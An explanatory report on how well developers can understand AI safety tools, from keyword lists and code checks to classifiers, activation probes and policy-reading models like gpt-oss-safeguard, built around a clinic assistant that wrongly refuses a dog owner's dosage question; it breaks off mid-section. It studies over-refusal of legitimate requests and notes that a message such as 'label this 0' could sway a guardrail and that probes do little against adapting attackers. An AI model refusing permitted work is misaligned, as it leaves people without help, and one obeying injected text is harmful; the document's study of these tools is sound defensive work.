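# How well developers can understand AI safety tools, and what transparent tools cost compared with opaque ones

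## What safety tools do and what their users need to know

AI safety tools are the techniques and software that developers use to make an AI system behave acceptably. Developers apply some during training, some while people are using the system, and some afterwards, in an audit. Examples include a ten-line script that searches messages for forbidden words and a neural network that scores text for violence. Companies tend to run several together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards around the company's Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work on the system as a whole, and offline detection.

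All of these tools make mistakes, and someone then has to find out what went wrong. This is easy with the word list but hard with the neural network, which returns a number without reasons. How well developers understand a tool affects how quickly they can repair it and what they can tell a person whose request it rejected. However, a tool that an engineer can read may be slower, more expensive, less accurate or easier to evade than an opaque one.

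In a hypothetical case, a veterinary clinic's developer builds an assistant for the clinic's website on a large AI company's language model. She gives it a policy, which is a set of written rules for what the system may and may not do. One rule is "do not state doses of medicine that would harm a person". A dog owner asks how much ibuprofen is dangerous for a 12 kg dog, and the assistant replies that it cannot help with that. The question is an ordinary one for a vet and may be urgent. The developer receives a complaint and has to find out whether the fault is in the rule, the tool that applies it, or the tool's setting.

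### One request, from training to audit

The first safety tools to affect how the model answers the owner's question were used during training, before he typed it. The company that makes a language model may train it with a reward model, a second model that scores answers so that the main model learns to produce high-scoring ones. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's safeguards staff discuss with its training teams how its Claude models should behave, and the two groups may update the reward models when tests turn up harmful answers. This kind of training can make a model tend to refuse certain questions, which means declining all or part of a request. The tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where the clinic's developer cannot read it.

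When the owner sends his message, it goes to the guardrails, which are components outside the main model that check inputs, outputs or actions and can block or change them. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to its Guardrails library, divides the checks into stages. Preflight checks run before the call to the model and can, for instance, mask personal data. Input checks run in parallel with the model and look for things like attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. Many guardrails are classifiers, models that assign content to categories such as allowed or disallowed, usually with a score. Others use cruder methods. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a stored list) alongside classifiers and reasoning models.

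If the message gets through, the main model writes an answer, which may be a refusal. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, which monitoring software can read. Software can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. Some interventions at this stage change the answer without blocking it. If one of Anthropic's classifiers finds signs that a user wants spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the response.

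An output guardrail then checks the finished answer. In the clinic's case, it might pass a reply that tells the owner to phone at once and block one that contains a figure in milligrams. Assistants that can take actions need checks on those too, and OpenAI's library can run one before and after each call an assistant makes to an outside program.

In the last stage, people or software go back over the records. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal a pattern of misuse that no single message would show. Auditors may also examine the model itself. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features, which people then try to name.

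Any of several components could therefore have produced the refusal the owner received, and he might have seen much the same apology from each. The developer first has to find out which one acted, and the logs may not show this. In OpenAI's library, for example, if a check cannot run (say, because its configuration names a model that does not exist), the request continues by default and the check returns the value that means "no violation". The developer can't tell from that value whether a message passed the check or was never checked. To get an error instead, the developer has to switch on a stricter mode.

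### Who needs to understand the tools

Engineers who train models can change almost everything about them, including the training data, the reward model and the parameters. When they find a fault, they need enough detail about it to know what to retrain.

The clinic's developer, by contrast, is an application developer, someone who configures tools that others have made. She writes the policy, picks the guardrails and sets their thresholds. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that developers like her could also restrict users to a limited set of prompts or to documents she already holds, or enable additional safety filters. None of this lets her alter the model. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the state of research into explaining AI, similarly distinguishes a model developer, who may want to modify parameters or training data, from an expert in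 some field, who may want to enforce a constraint but has no authority to retrain anything. The clinic's developer could not act on an explanation in terms of activations, even a true one.

People whose requests the system blocks can change even less. The dog owner can reword his question, look elsewhere or complain, and he needs enough information, in ordinary language, to choose between these. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, says more generally that groups of recipients differ in what they already know and so need different levels of detail. Companies expect some of their users to be in the owner's position. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, the safeguards' main focus.

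### Transparent tools, opaque tools and explanations

A tool is transparent if its user can both trace a decision to parts they can read and predict what changing a part will do. If the clinic's guardrail were a list of forbidden words, the developer could find "ibuprofen" on the list, delete it, and know before running anything that the owner's message would pass. An opaque tool gives a decision or a score without parts that its user can read and check.

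Conventional classifiers are opaque in this sense because they never receive the policy itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people gather thousands of examples and label them as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. If the clinic used one, the sentence about doses that would harm a person would appear only in the labellers' instructions, and editing it would do nothing until somebody relabelled the examples and retrained the classifier. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, the developer instead supplies the policy together with the content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. This gives her much more to read, but whether she can also predict what an edit to the policy will do depends on how closely the verdict follows the text.

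Researchers make a related distinction between models that are interpretable by design and explanations produced afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe an interpretable model as one whose makers specified its decision logic explicitly and kept it small enough for a person to follow. A post-hoc method produces an explanation of a model that nobody can read. Transparency also depends on who is using the tool. A probe's output may be informative to the engineer who trained the probe, while the clinic's developer may see only that a request failed.

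"Explanation" has no agreed definition, as the same paper points out. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) offers a workable one, in which an explanation is an answer to a user's question about the system. Any tool can then be described by the questions its output answers. A rationale is narrower, since it is only the reason a tool gives for its decision.

A rationale can sound convincing but give the wrong reason for a decision. Suppose the guardrail's rationale for blocking the dog owner's message is that it "requests a harmful dose of a medicine". The verdict may have come from something else, perhaps a drug's name appearing near the word "dangerous". If so, the developer could rewrite the rule about doses and the message would still be blocked. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and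 Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction and argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it. They add that no explanation is likely to be completely faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. It is therefore more sensible to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

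*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers the most practical version of the idea for an engineer, which is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. Researchers have devised other tests, which do not always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same scrutiny to tools described as transparent by design as to any other, which seems right. A developer who believes she understands a tool can check by predicting what changing one part will do, then making the change.

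### Four questions about a decision

Liao and colleagues sorted the questions people ask about AI systems into nine categories, including why a system gave a result, why it didn't give a different one, what would happen if the input changed, and how well the system performs. Four questions are enough for an engineer looking at a blocked request, and one of them arises because safety tools often enforce written rules.

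The clinic's developer may want to know which rule applied. A tool can report this without further explanation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes three output formats: a bare 0 or 1, a verdict with the rule's identifier, or a verdict with the identifier and a short rationale. The second format would identify the rule on harmful doses, so she wouldn't have to search the rest of the policy. It would not explain why a rule about people was applied to a question about a dog.

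An explanation of why the rule applied to this case has to connect the rule's wording with the facts of the message. Developers often don't have one available. OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check*, a guardrail in which a language model applies instructions that the developer writes, returns whether it flagged the message, a confidence score and the threshold. It gives a reason only if the developer has turned that setting on. The setting is off by default because the extra text makes each check slower and more expensive, and OpenAI advises leaving it off in live use. So when the dog owner complains, there may be no recorded reason. The developer can run his message again with reasons switched on, but she will get the rationale for a new decision, made under a different configuration from the one that blocked him.

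The result could change if the owner worded his message differently, or if the developer added an exception to the rule or moved the threshold. Scores help only with moving the threshold. If the log shows a score of 0.74 against a threshold of 0.70, she can work out that a threshold of 0.80 would have let the question through, but not what in the message produced the 0.74. She can often set the threshold even when the classifier belongs to someone else. Mozilla.ai's guide *OpenAI moderation guardrail* shows how to lower the score at which the guardrail acts, so that it blocks content OpenAI's own verdict would pass.

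The record of a single decision can't show how often a tool is wrong, so users need measures that cover many decisions. The two usual ones are recall, the share of violating cases that a tool catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 1,000 questions about medicines, of which 50 break the policy and 950 do not. A guardrail that flags 45 of the 50 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 19 of the 950, its false-positive rate is 2%. That looks small, but 19 of the guardrail's 64 flags, about three in ten, are on acceptable questions. To get these figures, somebody has to collect real or realistic messages and decide whether the policy allows each one. This work is hard to avoid because, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out, most guardrails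 rely on rules of thumb and have no proof that they cover every case.

A tool can answer some of these questions but not others. With the word list, developers can see which entry matched and what deleting it would do, but they don't know the error rate until someone measures it. A classifier may come with error rates carefully measured on thousands of labelled messages, but no explanation of its decision on the message that caused the complaint. A model that reads the policy can generate answers to the first two questions, but they may not accurately describe how it reached its decision.

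### The rule, the tool or the setting

The clinic's developer needs some of each kind of answer, because the three possible causes of her problem need different fixes. The rule itself may be at fault. It does not cover the owner's question if read strictly, since a dog is not a person, but it might if read for its purpose, because people take ibuprofen too and someone could invent a dog to get the figure. If two colleagues read the rule and disagree about the message, the rule is unclear, and she has to decide what the clinic wants and write that into the rule, because a better classifier won't solve the problem.

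If the colleagues agree that the rule permits the question, she has reason to suspect the tool. She can resubmit the message with another drug, another animal or a milder word than "dangerous", and see which changes alter the verdict. If the guardrail blocks every message containing a drug's name, it is not applying her rule, whatever rationale it prints. She may have to supply clearer examples, ask the maker to retrain it, or replace it.

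The threshold may be set too low if the tool scores clear violations well above the dog owner's question but flags both. Raising the threshold is the quickest of the three repairs and the easiest to misuse, because the change applies to every message the guardrail checks. If the real fault is in the wording of the rule, a higher threshold will let the dog owner's question through, but it may also let through questions about doses that would harm a person.

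## Rules in code, learned classifiers and probes

### Rules in code

Suppose the veterinary clinic lets its assistant refund appointment fees as well as answer questions. The language model decides when to request a refund, but the request goes to a function that the clinic's developer wrote, and she can put two checks at the top of it:

```
if booking.customer_id != session.customer_id:
    reject("This booking belongs to another customer.")
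if amount > 50 and not manager_approved:
    reject("Refunds above 50 pounds need a manager's approval.")
```

If a refund fails, the developer can see in the log which line stopped it and what values that line compared. She can also predict the effect of a change. Replacing 50 with 80 will let through unapproved refunds between 50 and 80 pounds and affect nothing else. Software engineers have long used checks like these to keep one customer out of another's account. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails when they constrain an AI agent, a model that can act by calling other programs.

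The checks also give a guarantee that training a model cannot. A refund of 60 pounds without approval will not go through, however the customer words his request or the model interprets it. This holds only if every refund passes through the function and the values it compares are correct. The clinic's code takes the customer's identity from his login, but Hong and colleagues had the agent supply the customer's ID as an extra argument when cancelling an airline ticket. Unless something else ties that ID to a login, the code guarantees that two IDs match, but not that the person in the conversation owns the ticket.

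Code of this kind compares values and cannot check what a sentence means. The clinic's rule against stating "doses of medicine that would harm a person" has no obvious translation into it. The developer could block every reply in which "mg" follows a number, but this check would also block a reply repeating the strength printed on a dog's prescription, and allow one that said "half a packet". She would know exactly what her check did, but it would not enforce the rule she wanted.

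### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues tried to measure how much such checks can cover. They first searched 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and security, looking for rules that agents were expected to follow. Forty-nine had no stated rules. Another 19 had only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with the key word left undefined. Only seven contained requirements precise enough to check against a record of what the agent did. Many developers may therefore have to write a proper policy before they can work out what code could enforce.

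The team then went through three policies sentence by sentence. Two came from existing benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. Language models generated the third, for an agent that handles medical records, so it may not match what a hospital would write. Code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements that applied to the agent's behaviour: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records.

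Most of the necessary code was simple. For 88 of the 93 requirements, it only had to check the values in a call, check the format of the model's output, make the user confirm an action, or replace the model's wording with a fixed message. The other five needed software that tracks the order of calls or the movement of information, for example to block all other actions until the user has logged in. Even simple code can require specialist knowledge, and the team left ten of the enforceable medical rules unwritten because they depended on facts that a doctor would have to supply, such as the right dosage units for each medicine.

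The requirements that code could not enforce were about tone, invented information, following a procedure in conversation, and common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could substitute a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code could enforce that rule, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

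People often worry that strict checks stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Hong and colleagues ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks, keeping the full policy in the agent's instructions both times.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
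| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero with the checks on, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocked and counted them. The figure also covers only the rules that code can enforce. The completion rates are more informative. The gains were statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical records, but not for the airline, which was tested on only 50 tasks. The medical result was also not significantly better than the 64% that the agent reached in a more basic set-up where it wrote its own web requests. These results suggest that the checks did no visible harm to the agents' work and sometimes helped. After looking through the records, the team suggest that the checks helped because a rejected call returns a message naming the broken requirement, which the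 agent can use to try again in a permitted way. The same message tells the clinic's developer why a refund failed.

### Classifiers that learn from labels

For rules about meaning, developers often use a classifier, which learns from messages that people have labelled as allowed or disallowed and never receives the policy itself. A training program runs the classifier on these messages many times, each time adjusting its parameters slightly to bring its score closer to the label. The classifier can learn any pattern that separates the two groups. If the clinic's disallowed examples all name a drug and the allowed ones rarely do, the classifier could do well in training by detecting drug names, a rule that nobody wrote and that appears in no line of the classifier.

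The labels are themselves judgements. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets under one scheme with 15 unsafe categories. Three language models labelled each conversation. They did not agree on 12,327 of the conversations (38%), so people had to settle those labels.

Mo and colleagues then tested existing guardrail classifiers on the relabelled conversations, using F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a tool's flags that are correct). The classifiers' average F1 for picking the right category ranged from 1% to 41% before further training on the new labels, and from 63% to 71% after it. LlamaGuard3-8B, for example, rose from 4% to 69%. The initial scores were probably low partly because the category names were new. But the classifiers' type and size had not changed, so the improvement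 came from the labels.

A boundary learned from one collection of messages may fit another badly. The team kept two of the nine sources out of training and tested four of the retrained classifiers on them. F1 for spotting unsafe conversations fell from about 91% to between 37% and 66%. Part of the drop probably reflects how few of the new conversations were unsafe, because F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer, even if a classifier is just as good at telling them apart. Accuracy over all conversations fell by only three to eight percentage points, and the F1 and accuracy figures together imply that unsafe conversations made up more than half of the first test but less than a quarter of the second. They also imply that the weakest of the four classifiers cannot have caught much more than a third of the unsafe conversations from the new sources. The clinic's developer would have to test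 a bought classifier on veterinary questions, whatever error rates its maker publishes.

### What the developer sees

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial moderation services that compare a risk score with a threshold. For the dog owner's question, the clinic's developer might see the category "dangerous substances" next to the score of 0.74 and the threshold of 0.70. The category comes from the provider's scheme, so it may not match any rule in the clinic's policy.

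A score of 0.74 means that the classifier ranks this message above one that scores 0.60. It would mean a 74% chance that the message breaks the rules only if somebody had collected messages like the clinic's and found that about 74% of those scoring 0.74 were violations. Some harmless subjects also get high scores. Kumar and colleagues give medical and legal discussions as examples, because they share vocabulary with harmful requests.

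Word highlighting can tell her a little more. The simplest method removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls. The effect of word *i* is

effect of word *i* = score of the whole message − score without word *i*

Suppose the classifier gives the question "How much ibuprofen is dangerous for a 12 kg dog?" a score of 0.74 (the numbers here are invented). The score is 0.31 without "dangerous", 0.58 without "ibuprofen" and 0.76 without "dog", so the effects of the three words are 0.43, 0.16 and −0.02. A display might colour "dangerous" dark red, "ibuprofen" pale red and "dog" hardly at all. The developer can see that "dangerous" raised the score most and that "dog" barely lowered it, although her rule is about people. She only needs permission to call the classifier again, not access to its internals.

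The highlighting can mislead when words overlap in meaning. If the owner had written both "ibuprofen" and a brand name for it, removing either would leave the other, so both might appear irrelevant even though together they raised the score a great deal. Removing a word can also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. Some simple classifiers add up a fixed weight for each word, and for them the highlighting shows the calculation exactly. In a neural network, the effect of each word depends on the others, so the highlighting is an approximation. It also doesn't show which rule the message broke, because the classifier has no rules.

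A developer can also look at the labelled training messages that most resemble the one in question. Software finds them by turning each message into a list of numbers and measuring the distances between lists. The developer might find that the five nearest examples were all questions about overdoses in people, all labelled disallowed, and that the training set contained no veterinary questions. She could then try adding some with the right labels. Their similarity would not prove that these five examples produced the score, since training blends the effects of every example. This method also requires the training data, which a company that sells access to a moderation service may not share. Without it, the developer has only the scores and whatever experiments she can run.

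### Rare violations and the threshold

Highlighting explains one decision at a time, but whether a classifier is usable depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% break the policy, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 violating messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Moderators therefore receive 10,940 flags, of which about 9% are right.

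The general formula, with *p* for the share of messages that violate the policy, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is very small, precision depends mostly on *f*. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add 50 correct flags and leave the 9,990 false flags unchanged. Halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision, to about 16%.

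The clinic's guardrail in the earlier example had a higher false-positive rate, at 2%, but about seven in ten of its flags were right because one in 20 of the clinic's medicine questions broke the policy, compared with one in 1,000 here. A developer who reads "95% recall, 1% false positives" in a supplier's brochure therefore can't tell whether the classifier will be useful or a nuisance until she estimates *p* for her own users.

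Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows show what the same classifier might do at a lower and a higher threshold. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Violations missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
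| 0.50 | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 200 | 44% |

Which row is best depends on what a flag does. If a flag blocks the message, the lowest threshold refuses 49,950 people who did nothing wrong to stop 40 more violations than the middle one. If a flag only sends the message to a second, more careful check, that many false flags might be acceptable. At the middle threshold, a moderator who spent one minute on each flag would need about 182 hours, and over 90% of that time would go on acceptable messages.

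### Probes

A separate classifier has to process the whole message itself. A probe saves this work by reading activations that the main model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses one line of arithmetic:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the activation vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers from inside the model. **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. With three made-up activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. A standard function then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, here about 0.65. Developers find **w** and *b* by training the probe on labelled examples, much as they train other classifiers.

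Probes take very little computation to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate how much in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads all of the model's layers (the successive stages of the network) needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

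The formula lets an engineer see how much each activation contributed to the score, but not what the activation represents. In the made-up example, the first activation contributed 1.6, more than anything else, yet it may represent nothing that has a name. Geometrically, **w** is a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. The engineer may call this direction "harmful dose" because she gave the training examples that label. But training required only that the direction separate those examples, and a direction for "talk about medicines" might have done so equally well.

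*Beyond the Black Box*, a study of AI agents from the bank Barclays (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), shows how this can happen. The researchers trained probes to read a model just before each step of a task. One predicted whether the step required a call to an outside program, and another predicted whether the call would be of low, medium or high risk. To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers trained them on activations that a sparse autoencoder had rewritten as separate features, and had a language model label some of the most important features. For the probe that predicted the need for a call, the top features had labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and, in the second of two models, "punctuation, numbers, list sequences". These are plausible signs that a task needs a calculator or a database, but they don't mean "this step needs an outside program".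 The labels are rough guesses from a few examples, so they are better evidence against the obvious reading of a probe than for any particular alternative.

The risk probe reflects its labels even more closely. Tatsat and Shater used keyword lists to sort calls into the three risk levels, and high risk covered actions such as registering a user, changing a password, sending an email or running a command. Many of the probe's most important features concerned passwords and logging in. They then applied the probe, without retraining, to tasks from another benchmark. In one share-trading task, it classed all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up information, so an engineer who trusted the name "risk" would have held up those two lookups as well.

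Probes were less accurate when they used sparse features, which people can inspect, than when they used raw activations. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe that predicts whether the agent needs to make a call was right 75.3% of the time with sparse features and 81.8% with raw activations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 71.4% and 81.0%. Even the more accurate GPT-OSS probe had a recall of about 82% and a false-positive rate of about 18%, which is too high for a guardrail that blocks steps by itself. Tatsat and Shater propose using such probes mostly to prompt a review, and they keep the less accurate version because an auditor can follow up on its results. In a small test on ten steps, switching off the ten most important features reversed four of the GPT-OSS probe's decisions. This is evidence about which features the probe uses, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show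 that the same features cause the agent to make a call.

A probe's direction can also generalise beyond its training examples. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that linear probes trained to detect errors in agents' calls also detected kinds of error absent from their training when applied to a model's middle layers. This suggests that the probes had learned more than the surface features of familiar mistakes. Their performance varied with the model's size, the layer and the model's later training, so an engineer has to repeat the test for each new model.

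### Probes as production guardrails

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published details of probes they developed for live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because legitimate security work uses the same language. They compared several kinds of probe with language models prompted to act as classifiers. The table gives some of their results for a plain linear probe, the probe they chose for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

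| Measure | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Recall, short attack prompts | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Recall, attacks inside very long prompts | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Recall, attacks spread over a conversation | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |

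The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens hardly changes the result. When Kramár and colleagues used the maximum of a running average instead, the probe caught 98% of the attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The meaning of **w** was the same in both versions, which differed only in how they combined the token scores.

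The chosen probe passes the activations through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, and reports the highest average. It is no longer a single readable line of arithmetic, and most of its gain over the linear probe depends on this added complexity. An engineer could still look up which ten tokens produced the maximum, so she would know where in a long prompt to look, but not what was wrong there.

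To set the threshold, the team had to decide how much each kind of error mattered. They gave a false positive on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless security question 2. This favours the great majority of users, who never mention security, over the smaller number who work in it and will see more mistaken flags. Another company could read these weights and disagree with them.

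The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The best results came from using the probe's score when it was very high or very low, and sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues also report that their probes do little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

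Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, which screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the main model is writing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained further for this task. The threshold can be low because a flag from the probe only uses some extra computing time. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing needed by an earlier design that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange.

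The 0.05% includes any real violations, so the false-positive rate on that traffic can't have been much higher. Measuring recall would require knowing how many violations the traffic contained. The nearest substitute is a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. The best linear probe, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as few as the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the Haiku classifier did, possibly because its direction partly tracks technical science as well as weapons, which would be hard to tell from **w** itself.

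The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so Cunningham and colleagues combined them. For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. An engineer investigating a refusal can see how much each part contributed, but neither score comes with a reason she could give the user.

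## Models that apply a written policy

A policy-reading guardrail takes the developer's rules along with the content to be checked, and can return its reasoning and a rule number as well as a verdict. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download, run and modify them.

### From policy to verdict

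The veterinary clinic's developer would have to rewrite her rule before using it this way. "Do not state doses of medicine that would harm a person" is an instruction to the assistant, whereas the guardrail needs a description of the messages it should flag. OpenAI recommends giving a policy four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and a few short examples close to the boundary. Hers might look like this:

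```
INSTRUCTIONS
Label the message 1 if it breaks a rule below, otherwise 0.
Return the label, the rule's number and a one-sentence rationale.

DEFINITIONS
Harmful dose: an amount of a medicine likely to cause injury.

VIOLATES (1)
M1. Asks for a prescription medicine without an appointment.
M2. Asks for or states a dose of medicine that would harm a person.

SAFE (0)
M3. Asks how to give a medicine that the clinic has prescribed.

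EXAMPLES
"What dose of paracetamol would make an adult ill?" -> 1, M2
"Can I give the dog her tablet with food?" -> 0
```

She sends the policy as the system message and the dog owner's question as the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another, so her software can store the reasoning and act only on the answer. She can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At higher settings the model takes longer but can follow more of the policy and work out how its rules interact. For the question about ibuprofen and a 12 kg dog, it might return this (an invented but plausible verdict):

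```
{"violation": 1, "policy_category": "M2",
 "rationale": "Asks what amount of a common human medicine is dangerous."}
```

The developer now knows which rule to look at. She decides that the clinic wants to answer such questions, and adds a sentence to the rule:

```
M2. Asks for or states a dose of medicine that would harm a person.
    Doses for animals do not break this rule.
```

She runs the owner's message again and gets a 0. The change took a minute and needed no retraining. Before deploying the new policy, she could run it on last month's messages to see what else it changes.

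### How OpenAI trained and tested the models

gpt-oss-safeguard grew out of an internal tool that OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement: the model received a policy and some content, reasoned about them and chose a label, and earned a reward if the label matched the judgement of human experts. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI applied the same approach to gpt-oss, its existing pair of open general-purpose models.

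Because staff can change Safety Reasoner's policies quickly, OpenAI often launches a product with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns how people use it. Safety reasoning can take a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with four other models on three tests. In the first test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it judged the content correctly under every one. The other two tests used public collections of labelled messages.

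| Model | Every policy right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score is better than it looks because the test counts a case as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. If the test involved five policies (OpenAI does not give the number) and a model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right in 0.86⁵, or about 47%, of cases. It is more useful to compare the results with those of the gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from. The extra training added 11 to 14 percentage points on the test with several policies and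 only two to four on the public collections, so it seems to have helped most where the model had to keep track of the rules. The larger model did no better than the smaller one on the public collections, so the clinic's developer might reasonably start with the smaller.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. OpenAI therefore runs cheaper classifiers first. It also found that each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, work best. A company with a long rulebook would have to condense it or split it up.

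OpenAI did not train the chain of thought directly, and it warns that the reasoning may include policy language that neither OpenAI nor the developer wrote. If the clinic's developer read that M2 "also covers pets", she would have to check whether she had written that.

In the same report, OpenAI tested whether a user's message could get the models to print a phrase that their instructions told them to withhold. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b withheld the phrase in 51% of these tests, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. This result may matter more than OpenAI suggests, because a guardrail reads what the public writes, and a message could contain the sentence "label this 0". OpenAI considers the result less important because it does not intend the safeguard models to talk to the public.

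OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the two models since. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-written policies for the existing models, and its *Safety* news page lists no successor among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Microsoft's catalogue page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* is labelled "Version: 2" but describes the same model.

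### Checking that the edit caused the new verdict

The dog owner's question passed after the developer edited M2, which suggests that the edit worked, but there are at least two other explanations. The first is chance. A reasoning model samples its words, so it can reach different verdicts on the same input. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on policy-reading guardrails, tested one small reasoning model 15 times on the same 100 examples at various settings for randomness. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, so some of its verdicts must have changed between runs under the same policy.

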